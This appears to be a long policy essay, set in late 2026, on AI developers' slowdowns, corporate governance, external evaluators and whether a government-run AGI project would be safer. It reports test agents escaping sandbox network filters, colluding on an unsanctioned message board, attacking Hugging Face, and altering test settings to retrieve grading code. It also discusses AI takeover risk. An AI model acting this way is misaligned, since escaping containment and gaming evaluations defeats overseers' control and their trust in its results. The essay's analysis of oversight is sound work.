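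OpenAI paused training again in September. On September 20, an agent meant to retrieve information exploited a gap in its test environment's network filter and reached a public chatbot on the internet. An automated monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes and alerted human reviewers 3 minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报 (2026). OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its newest models but kept ChatGPT running. It abandoned the training run involved and planned a new one with more alignment work.

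*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) links the pause to a wider set of incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites. OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar". The training pause ended on October 1, after 11 days. The company had said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

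On November 30, Amodei announced Anthropic's next slowdown, which did not follow an incident. The company had delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. The delay will grow if progress by January is unsatisfactory, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Six weeks is a large share of Anthropic's lead. Raschka's comparison of benchmark scores implied that the leading company was at most about 93 days ahead of the next, and 42 days is 45 percent of that.

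Anthropic may have given up much less than it seems. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company had finished a round of initial training and would have spent those weeks refining the results anyway. Outsiders can't easily tell. Investors apparently didn't see the pause as a sacrifice, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it is consistent with OpenAI's own slowdown that autumn, which meant that neither company had fallen far behind the other.

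In February, Karnofsky had expected a lone pause to make Anthropic "look deluded" and to help its rivals raise money and recruit. In November, a lone delay by Anthropic coincided with a jump in its share price. The reaction was probably different because the summer's incidents had made the danger easier to believe, and because more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development. The letter also weakens one argument for a safety-focused leader, because it shows that worried staff work at all the large developers.

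Some critics want companies to do much more. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that companies needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just ad hoc decisions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. On that view, a safety-focused company can slow down only as much as its lead over a rival it considers worse allows.

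### Faster research and a proposal for limits

Anthropic's research was speeding up while its leaders were calling for a slowdown. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access to the company's internal data and interviewed staff. In November, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). METR attributed much of the increase to help from AI.

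This shows that a company's concern about speed is a poor guide to how fast it actually moves when others are close behind. Its calls for a slowdown can still be sincere. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei cites the same acceleration as a reason to slow down and says that doing so properly requires coordination.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On November 10, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The threshold is hard to apply, and Anthropic had revised its definition only a week before July 15. But if the models had already crossed it by then, a company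 with plenty of expertise and good intentions was months late in recognising its own warning sign.

Regulation could also make it practical for a company to slow down without a secure lead. ABC News reported that, in the essay announcing Anthropic's delay, Amodei also called for legislation to block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. He also wants speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds the next.

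Beaumont reports that Altman has also called for a slowdown, warning that companies lack adequate safeguards to control the most capable systems. But competitors can't simply agree among themselves to slow down. Amodei writes in the September essay that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

If every close competitor were bound by the same limits, and outsiders could check compliance, the competitors could all slow down without any of them needing a lead. A leader might still help bring this about. Karnofsky notes that the party ahead in a race can most credibly offer a draw, because nobody will suspect it of trying to avoid defeat.

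### Does the label predict behaviour?

Over the summer, agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic took real-world actions against instructions, and the two companies explained this in similar ways, as Nolan notes. Both pointed to their reinforcement learning environments, in which models learn by trial and error to earn rewards and sometimes learn to cheat for them. Redwood Research, an outside group that OpenAI brought in, concluded that OpenAI's agents were trying to get high scores, not pursuing a longer-term scheme. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was willing to take harmful actions to complete its task.

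Amodei, who is not a neutral judge, considers the incidents at other companies, including Anthropic, similar to OpenAI's but less severe. So the company best known for its focus on safety may have done somewhat better, but it had the same kind of failure. Counting incidents would not settle whether it did better, because a developer that searches less thoroughly will report fewer. Anthropic found three escapes from test environments by reviewing more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs, 北京商报 reports, and two affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

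Ratings of whole companies give the label a little more support. In the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and other developers a D or lower. These grades cover policies and practices as well as models, but they are a year old and predate both version 3.0 and the summer's incidents. Because Anthropic and OpenAI tied and the large gap is between the top three developers and the rest, the grades give more reason to prefer Anthropic as a leader over one of the low scorers than over OpenAI.

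### When a careful entrant makes things safer

A safety-focused company can be more careful than its rivals and still make the world less safe by joining the race. Suppose that any existing developer has a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it leads, and that a careful newcomer has a 15 percent chance. If the newcomer has a 40 percent chance of taking the lead, the average risk becomes

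0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 30% = 24%.

Its entry lowers the risk by 6 percentage points, so it does good only if it adds less than 6 points through extra racing. More generally, it can afford to add its chance of leading multiplied by the difference between its own risk and that of the others. The numbers are illustrative, but small changes in them matter a great deal:

| Newcomer's chance of leading | Newcomer's risk | Others' risk after entry | Average risk | Extra racing risk it can afford |
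|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 15% | 30% | 24% | 6 points |
| 20% | 15% | 30% | 27% | 3 points |
| 40% | 25% | 30% | 28% | 2 points |
| 40% | 15% | 28% | 22.8% | 7.2 points |

The third row describes a newcomer that becomes less careful under competition. The fourth includes a modest Race to the Top, in which the newcomer's example makes the others slightly safer. Amodei thinks this effect is strong, but nobody can rerun the past few years without Anthropic, so the extra racing risk is largely a matter of judgement. A newcomer close to the front also shortens the lead of whoever is ahead, which is a harm if the single-leader argument is right.

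Staying in the race is a different decision from entering it. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggests that Amodei might see about an 80 percent chance of a good outcome if Anthropic moves quickly, and about 60 percent if someone else does. Stopping alone would then be a bad bet, because if Anthropic has a 40 percent chance of leading, staying raises the chance of a good outcome by 8 percentage points. Leaving would reduce the racing only if the remaining companies slowed down, and they might hire Anthropic's researchers instead.

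Any company can do this calculation with numbers that favor it. If three developers each believe they are the careful one, with a 15 percent risk, all three will enter, much as in the trap Tan describes. The 15 percent figure is most credible when it comes from outsiders with access to the company's systems, and METR's disagreement over the July models is a reason not to rely on the company's own estimate.

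### From a close race to a secure lead

Restraint in a close race is fairly good evidence about a company's values, because competition gives it a reason not to hold back. The pauses of 2026 show that OpenAI and Anthropic can notice dangerous behaviour and stop some of their work in response. But the pauses lasted between 11 days and several weeks, and most followed embarrassing incidents. They are weak evidence that either company would wait two years if it could, with investors asking why a finished product was sitting unused.

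Failures in a close race are harder to interpret. Competition may explain why Anthropic accelerated while asking for a slowdown, and a secure lead would remove that pressure. It would do less to keep the company from overestimating its own security or recognizing too late that it had crossed a threshold. Commercial motives would also remain. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic should balance risk reduction against business needs in a fairly normal way, partly because it would not otherwise stay competitive. A dominant company would not have that concern, but it would still have revenue to lose, like the monopolist in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

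A company with no serious rival would also face less of the pressure that currently keeps companies careful. The Race to the Top works because researchers and customers can go elsewhere. Such a company would have less reason to fear losing them, at the time when its decisions began to matter most.

Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead is the most direct evidence of what a safety-focused company would do with a secure lead, but it is untested. Anthropic must be ready to hold a model back once it concludes that the model is highly capable and that no competitor is close. Staff may therefore feel pressure to find that a competitor is just behind them, much as they felt pressure under the old policy to find that their models had not crossed a dangerous threshold.

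## Who could hold a dominant AI company to account?

Investors, employees, courts and governments can all put pressure on an AI company today because it needs their money, labour or permission. A company with a secure lead would need some of them less, particularly once its AI did most of the work.

Forethought distrusts corporate governance because nobody designed or tested it for controlling political power. If a company's AGI obeys the chief executive, Forethought thinks a de facto autocracy is likely. Even if the company's governing bodies kept the chief executive in check, the largest shareholders would have ultimate control, and they probably represent a small fraction of society.

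A board's strongest sanction is to dismiss the chief executive. Dismissal normally works because banks stop accepting the old chief executive's signature, staff take orders from the new one, and a court settles any dispute. A chief executive whose AI systems ran the company and obeyed only them could ignore a dismissal unless someone outside the company enforced it.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

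Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19, 2026, and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The prospectus, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes five classes of shares:

| Class | Holder | Voting power | Share in profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, co-founders and other investors | One vote per share, at most 49.9% in total | Yes |
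| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general shareholder matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its public purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty. Anthropic's listing made suing easier, because shareholders of a listed company need only $2 million worth of shares to sue. Shareholders of an unlisted company need 2 percent, which would be worth $30 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation reported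 in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* But courts defer to directors who make an informed and disinterested decision, so most suits would probably fail.

Anthropic warns that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The co-founders own about 240 million Class A shares each, or roughly a tenth of the company between them, and would keep their controlling vote even if they gave away 98 percent of those shares. They lose that control once fewer than three of them remain in their joint company for 90 days. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares, so Forethought's worry about the largest shareholders doesn't quite fit Anthropic, where the founders' control is the greater concern.

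The main check on them is the Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. It chooses four of the seven directors, and those four could outvote the others to dismiss the chief executive or hold back a model. The trustees themselves have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). It is also unclear who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, said he had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

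The Trust can also weaken itself by leaving a seat empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of the four directors chosen by the Trust resigned in May, and that the Trust had not chosen a replacement by early October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three by shareholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, entitled to break ties. The Trust could have restored its majority at any time by filling the seat.

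The most serious criticism is that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees vote with them, as Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Its four current members are the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Before the listing, loops complained that the Trust's founding agreement was secret, so outsiders could not see how others might dissolve the Trust.

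Anthropic declined to comment on its structure to Reuters, but its prospectus defends the arrangement, calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It also says directors would have to follow the public-benefit provisions even if someone with no commitment to the mission acquired the Trust's share. Frazier thinks the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission, though it also raises doubts about the trustees' independence. The arrangement is a reasonable defence against investors who want faster profits, but it does little about the danger Forethought describes, in which the founders are the people who need checking.

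### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26 percent of it but can appoint and remove every director, under a memorandum OpenAI signed with California's attorney general. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Stokel-Walker reports that otherwise chief executive Sam Altman or a designee decides whether to release it.

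On paper, this is a clearer power to stop a release than any Anthropic has given its Trust. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, and Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it was "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to limit the overlap. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the commercial board's meetings but can't vote.

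OpenAI's board has used its strongest power, firing the chief executive, only once. On November 17, 2023, it dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and four days later he was back. Most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety, so the episode is weak evidence about whether a board could stop a dangerous model. But it suggests that a legal right to dismiss the chief executive isn't enough to hold him to account when staff and investors side with him.

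### When the staff are no longer needed

OpenAI's employees prevailed in 2023 because the company could not run without them. Staff could use the same power against a chief executive who tried to misuse AI. Anthropic's employees also have a formal role through their Class E shares, which Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) describes as tie-breakers on some corporate issues.

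Employees may lose the leverage that comes from threatening to quit just when it matters most. Once a model can replace all of a company's researchers and engineers, a walkout will stop very little. Staff could still warn outsiders, and California protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but a company that needs few people will have few employees who could notice a problem and report it.

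### Inspectors who can publish but not give orders

Both companies have recently given outsiders access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff members have access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

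OpenAI followed a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). It reached agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

Anthropic redacted the November estimate of its acceleration, removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said this evidence could help other developers speed up too. Readers therefore have to take much of the estimate on trust. Still, METR was able to state publicly that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, which few outsiders could have discovered.

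Anthropic likens METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. Bank examiners report to an agency that can order a bank to change its practices, whereas METR can only publish what it finds. Publication puts the most pressure on a company that fears losing customers or recruits. Both companies also agreed to inspection voluntarily, and unless a law requires inspection, a dominant company could let the arrangement lapse.

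### Regulators and lawsuits

California requires large AI developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The European Union can fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover and restrict or withdraw a model from its market. These penalties would hurt more, but they would not prevent an American company from developing the model at home.

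In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) objects that developers write their own safety frameworks and so decide which risks are tolerable. If a law only requires a company to follow its own framework, the company could comply fully and still build something dangerous.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

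California sued OpenAI on November 16 over the July break-in at Hugging Face. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another by OpenAI, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring their test. OpenAI says that on July 19 five agents also ran commands on its own research computers, changed the test's settings and retrieved private grading code. According to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI* (2026), the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If the state wins, other developers will find it harder to blame bad luck when a test agent escapes.

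Lawsuits can force a company to hand over documents, and a court can order it to change its practices. The prospect of damages also gives a company a reason to be careful. But a company can't pay more than it has. If an AI accident killed a million people, the loss would be $13 trillion at $13 million per life, which is close to the figure US agencies use. That is almost nine times Anthropic's expected valuation. Anthropic would bear at most about 12 percent of the cost, so even a perfectly enforced liability rule would leave it with too little reason for caution. And after an irreversible loss of control or a successful power grab, there might be no court able to enforce a judgment.

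### Rules inside the model

A company can also try to restrain itself through its AI. People who seize power have usually needed soldiers, officials and other helpers, some of whom refused. If AI systems take over that work, they could provide the same protection by refusing to help.

Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude (January 2026), which describes the character and values the company wants its models to have, Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Helping someone seize extreme and illegitimate military, economic or societal control is one of the few things it must never do. In judging whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether people acquired it through a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can check it, and whether its holders act openly.

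OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". The late-2025 edition of its Model Spec, the equivalent of Anthropic's constitution, ruled out using its models for mass surveillance, persecution or eroding participation in civic processes. OpenAI could override the highest-ranking rules only by changing the Spec, not by instructing a deployed model. It has since reorganised the text. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) lists human agency among five values but makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets.

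The companies that write these texts can rewrite them. Anthropic's constitution also directs Claude not to undermine the company's ability to correct, retrain or shut it down. This has a good safety reason, since a model might have acquired bad values without anyone noticing. But Claude may then refuse an improper order from Anthropic's leaders without stopping them from training a successor that obeys. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's mainline, general-access models, not every specialised model the company trains. Singhal observes that the same few companies write a model's "conscience" and define what counts as its failure.

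A model's built-in refusal offers more protection against a rogue employee or a hasty order than against leaders who control training and could train it out. It could still slow those leaders down, because retraining takes time and may leave traces that staff or inspectors notice. An outside veto over changes to the model's rules would make the refusal a stronger check, if inspectors could confirm which rules the company had used to train its internal models.

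### Would the home government stay stronger?

Forethought's own argument suggests a defense of companies, which is that a company is the easiest leader to check because its government could seize it. Any other leader would be harder to restrain, since no higher authority can send the police to a national government.

The US government has shown that it can put heavy pressure on a leading AI developer. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation. A month later, an appeals court upheld another, made under a different law, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The appeals court accepted the government's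 argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The government had real power over the company, but it used that power because Anthropic insisted on limits to how the military could use its model.

How long the government stays more powerful than the company depends on what AI can do. Officials can shut down a company's data centres as long as the centres need power from the grid and police can reach them. Forethought thinks that a project with superintelligence might quickly raise its own army and disarm every other military without bloodshed. A company that could do this would have no reason to fear being seized.

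The government therefore has to act before the company is beyond its reach. Suppose a company gets there three months after automating its research. A government that takes four months to notice the danger, agree on a response and overcome legal challenges would be too late. One with inspectors on site and a plan ready might act within two weeks. California filed its suit four months after the Hugging Face break-in, even though the break-in was public knowledge.

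The government's position could also weaken well before a company had an army. If its military and intelligence agencies came to depend on the company's models, shutting down the company would damage the government's defences. Officials might even rely on those models for advice about whether to shut it down.

If the government seized the company, it would gain control of the most powerful AI in the world. The easier a company is to seize, the more the case for letting it lead depends on which government could seize it.

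## Would a democratic government run the leading project more safely?

The United States government is best placed to take over a leading AI company, since most of the leading companies and most of the world's AI chips are American. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a way to do this without nationalising anything. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can compel companies to accept defence contracts and can control the distribution of scarce supplies. The government might in effect ban other AGI projects by claiming the computing power that large training runs need. Whether this would work without approval from Congress or the courts is disputed.

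### The case for a national project

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects the US government to take charge of AGI development within a few years. He argues that start-ups can't keep out a superpower's spies, and that a democracy shouldn't leave a technology with such military power to a few executives. He also wants the United States to have a long enough lead that it can spend months of it on alignment when the danger is greatest.

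In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposes that an "entente" of democracies take the lead in AI. It would secure the chip supply chain, use AI to gain military superiority, and offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. In January 2025, he wrote that export controls might create a temporarily unipolar world in which only the United States and its allies had the best models. His plan relies on democratic governments using the lead well, though it doesn't require a state-run project.

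A government has some clear advantages over a company. Voters can remove it, whereas Anthropic's public shareholders can't outvote its founders. A government can also require every developer in the country to pause, so the least careful company doesn't benefit from continuing. A single national project would need only one set of danger thresholds, which Hastings-Woodhouse considers a key advantage.

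Better security may be the strongest practical argument for a government-run project, because a rival that steals a model erases much of the lead. Belfield (2024) reported in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no AI company met even the third of RAND's five security levels, so none was likely to stop criminal gangs or disloyal insiders. A company might need help from its home country's intelligence agencies to protect its models against other states.

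The physicist Max Tegmark rejected Amodei's plan in an October 2024 essay, *The Hopium Wars*. He argued that developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so a democracy that won the race would probably lose control of its AI just as a dictatorship would. He wanted each country to impose binding safety standards on its own companies instead. Alignment is no easier for a democratic government, so a democratic lead reduces this danger only if the government uses it to slow down.

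### Merging American projects into one

Davidson and Hadshar examine a merger in detail in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024).

| Consideration | In favour of one project | Against one project | Their tentative view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing at home | No western competitor to beat | Regulation could slow several projects too | Less racing, but perhaps not much less |
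| Racing with China | A longer US lead would reduce the pressure | China might centralise too, or blockade Taiwan | Racing would probably intensify |
| Pace | Pooled chips speed up the work | Bureaucracy and less innovation slow it down | Unclear |
| Security | Fewer systems to defend, with government help | Earlier and more serious attacks | Harder to steal from, but a more tempting target |
| Power | Designers could add checks and balances | No western rival, and closer ties to the government | Much more concentrated power |

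Whether a merger would lengthen the American lead depends on China's response. If a merger brought American AGI forward by six months and Chinese AGI by two, the lead would grow by four months. If China instead gained eight months by centralising its own projects, the lead would shrink by two months.

Power would become more concentrated partly because fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose misconduct. A project without competitors would also have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have only weaker ones. And it would work more closely with the White House than any one of several companies could, if only because the president would have one project to deal with instead of several.

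Davidson and Hadshar conclude that it is very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad. Their best guess is that it would be bad on balance, because it would concentrate power. They think how well a project is designed matters more than how many projects there are.

They also list ways they could be wrong. Regulators might fail to control the race at home, or China might lack the chips to speed up. The second possibility looks more plausible now than it did in 2024, given Epoch AI's estimate that only about a tenth of the world's AI computing power has gone to China.

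Critics reply that fewer projects would be safer, partly for the reason behind the urn argument. Similar reasoning applies to security, since a thief needs to break into only one project. If three projects each have a 10 percent chance of losing a model to a rival, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. A single project that attracted more attacks would still be safer if its chance of losing a model stayed below that figure.

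Some critics also think a merger would slow progress, as large government programmes often do, and they would welcome the delay. They would compare one project with several at the same level of capability, not on the same date. If a national project reached superintelligence two years later than separate projects would have, everyone would have two more years to prepare.

Much of the disagreement is about how likely AI systems are to take over. Davidson and Hadshar put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent. Suppose a merger cuts the risk of an AI takeover by a quarter but adds 4 percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. The merger would lower an 8 percent takeover risk by 2 points and a 40 percent risk by 10, so someone with the lower estimate should oppose it and someone with the higher estimate should support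 it.

### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AGI development, but proposes seven features that would make such a project less dangerous. The last column below gives this report's own judgement, based mostly on the precedents she describes, of whether an ordinary ministry could deliver each feature.

| Feature | What it involves | Could an ordinary ministry deliver it? |
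|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Regular reports, an emergency channel to the top and protection for dissenters | Mostly, since agencies already have similar channels |
| Pause protocols | Any technician can halt a training run, and longer pauses need senior approval | Partly, since reliable danger thresholds don't exist yet |
| Board oversight | Technical experts can block the training or internal use of a model | No, Congress would have to give the board its powers |
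| Audit and risk monitoring | Auditors check the safety work, and a separate team estimates the risk of catastrophe | Partly, since few auditors understand advanced AI |
| Geopolitics division | Staff track rivals and plan for crises such as theft or military threats | Yes |
| Verification project | Researchers develop ways to check compliance with a treaty | Yes, through a national laboratory |
| Automated research plan | The board limits what AI systems may do in AI research | No, it depends on the board and has no close precedent |

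Governments are good at some of what a safe project needs. In 1959, the United States set up a system for sending urgent intelligence warnings to the president and other top officials. Within a year, the system had cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

The board would be much harder to create. Its closest model in some respects is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose experts can inspect nuclear weapons facilities and make recommendations that the Department of Energy is free to reject. An AGI board would need a veto, so technical teams would have to convince a supermajority of its members that a model was safe before training it, using it internally or giving it more access.

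Hastings-Woodhouse thinks nobody can yet make a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's. So a project that followed her rules would probably have to pause. Its leaders would have to accept the pause after telling the public they were racing to beat China.

Safeguards that rest on a president's authority can also end when that president leaves office. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to tell the government about their largest training runs and share the results of safety tests. Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

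### An administration that wants to win

On September 12, 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown. Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed, but Trump did not. Speaking in Ireland the next day, he blamed unnamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that "won't happen" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He said he wanted to keep the American lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins", and that winning would help address the risks. A day later he said the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*). He did accept that some regulation was necessary, and *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (ABC News, 2026) reports that he denied playing down the risks.

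OpenAI paused its frontier training a week after Trump's remarks in Ireland. In a national project, a president who thought the warnings were exaggerated could have overruled that decision. In this case at least, moving control from companies to an elected government would probably have made a pause less likely.

The administration has since taken some modest steps. On September 29, Trump announced an accord with AI companies that includes internal and external reviews of their technology (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). He also created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). The task force has told companies to report incidents in which their AI misbehaves (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work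 with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

The executive branch is divided over AI oversight. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, have encouraged some oversight, including voluntary reviews of top models, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all undergone. David Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael worry more about slowing companies down. Scott Kupor, who co-chairs the task force, argues that rigid laws would soon be obsolete, which is a reasonable concern in a field that changes this fast. But he also said everyone in the administration agreed that "we need to win".

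### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is evidence of how a democratic government reacts to limits on its own conduct, though it concerned how the government may use AI rather than how fast anyone should develop it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events, drawing on the appeals court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but kept its bans on autonomous warfare and domestic mass surveillance. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, directed officials to put "any lawful use" clauses into AI contracts. On February 24, he gave Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, three days to accept one. Anthropic refused, and on March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply chain risk. The Pentagon then ordered Anthropic's products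 removed within 180 days.

The courts have disagreed. The California court had sided with Anthropic over a parallel designation, but on September 25 the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's decision under a 2018 procurement law, finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's security concerns.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he failed to give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since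 2018. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

The democratic argument for the Pentagon's position is that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide what the armed forces may lawfully do, and that Congress can change the law if it allows too much. However, the law can lag years behind the technology, and until it catches up, a supplier's refusal may be the only limit. A government that built its own models would not face that limit because it would have no supplier.

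### The strike on a school in Minab

The US-Israeli war on Iran began on February 28, the day after Hegseth's deadline. That morning, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). The American military was using Maven, a Palantir system that helps it find and select targets.

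How much Maven contributed is still disputed. Bloomberg reported that the system recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a person made the final decision. Officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review told Bloomberg that old intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI all contributed, so Erfan's headline puts too much of the blame on AI. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026), Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly used Claude at the time, but Amodei said in June that he didn't know whether Claude had any part in the strike.

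If the officials are right, the Pentagon relied on AI to work faster while cutting the staff who might have caught its mistakes. A national AGI project would be tempted to do the same. But choosing targets in a war is very different from deciding whether to train a model, and this evidence comes from a single strike.

The response to the Iran school strike shows democratic accountability working slowly. An independent investigation began in March, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). The Pentagon had still not released them by November 26, almost nine months after the strike (Newsweek, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by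 AI*, November 2026). Under many authoritarian governments, no legislator could have made that demand, and journalists might never have learned about the review.

### A secret project in a democracy

The Manhattan Project is the closest precedent for a national AGI project. A democracy ran it, but voters didn't know it existed. Congress funded it, though very few members knew what the money was for, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945.

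The United States, a democracy, did not slow down the Manhattan Project after learning that it was far ahead of the rival it feared. The project had begun as a race against Nazi Germany, but by late 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but nearly everyone else carried on, and the United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

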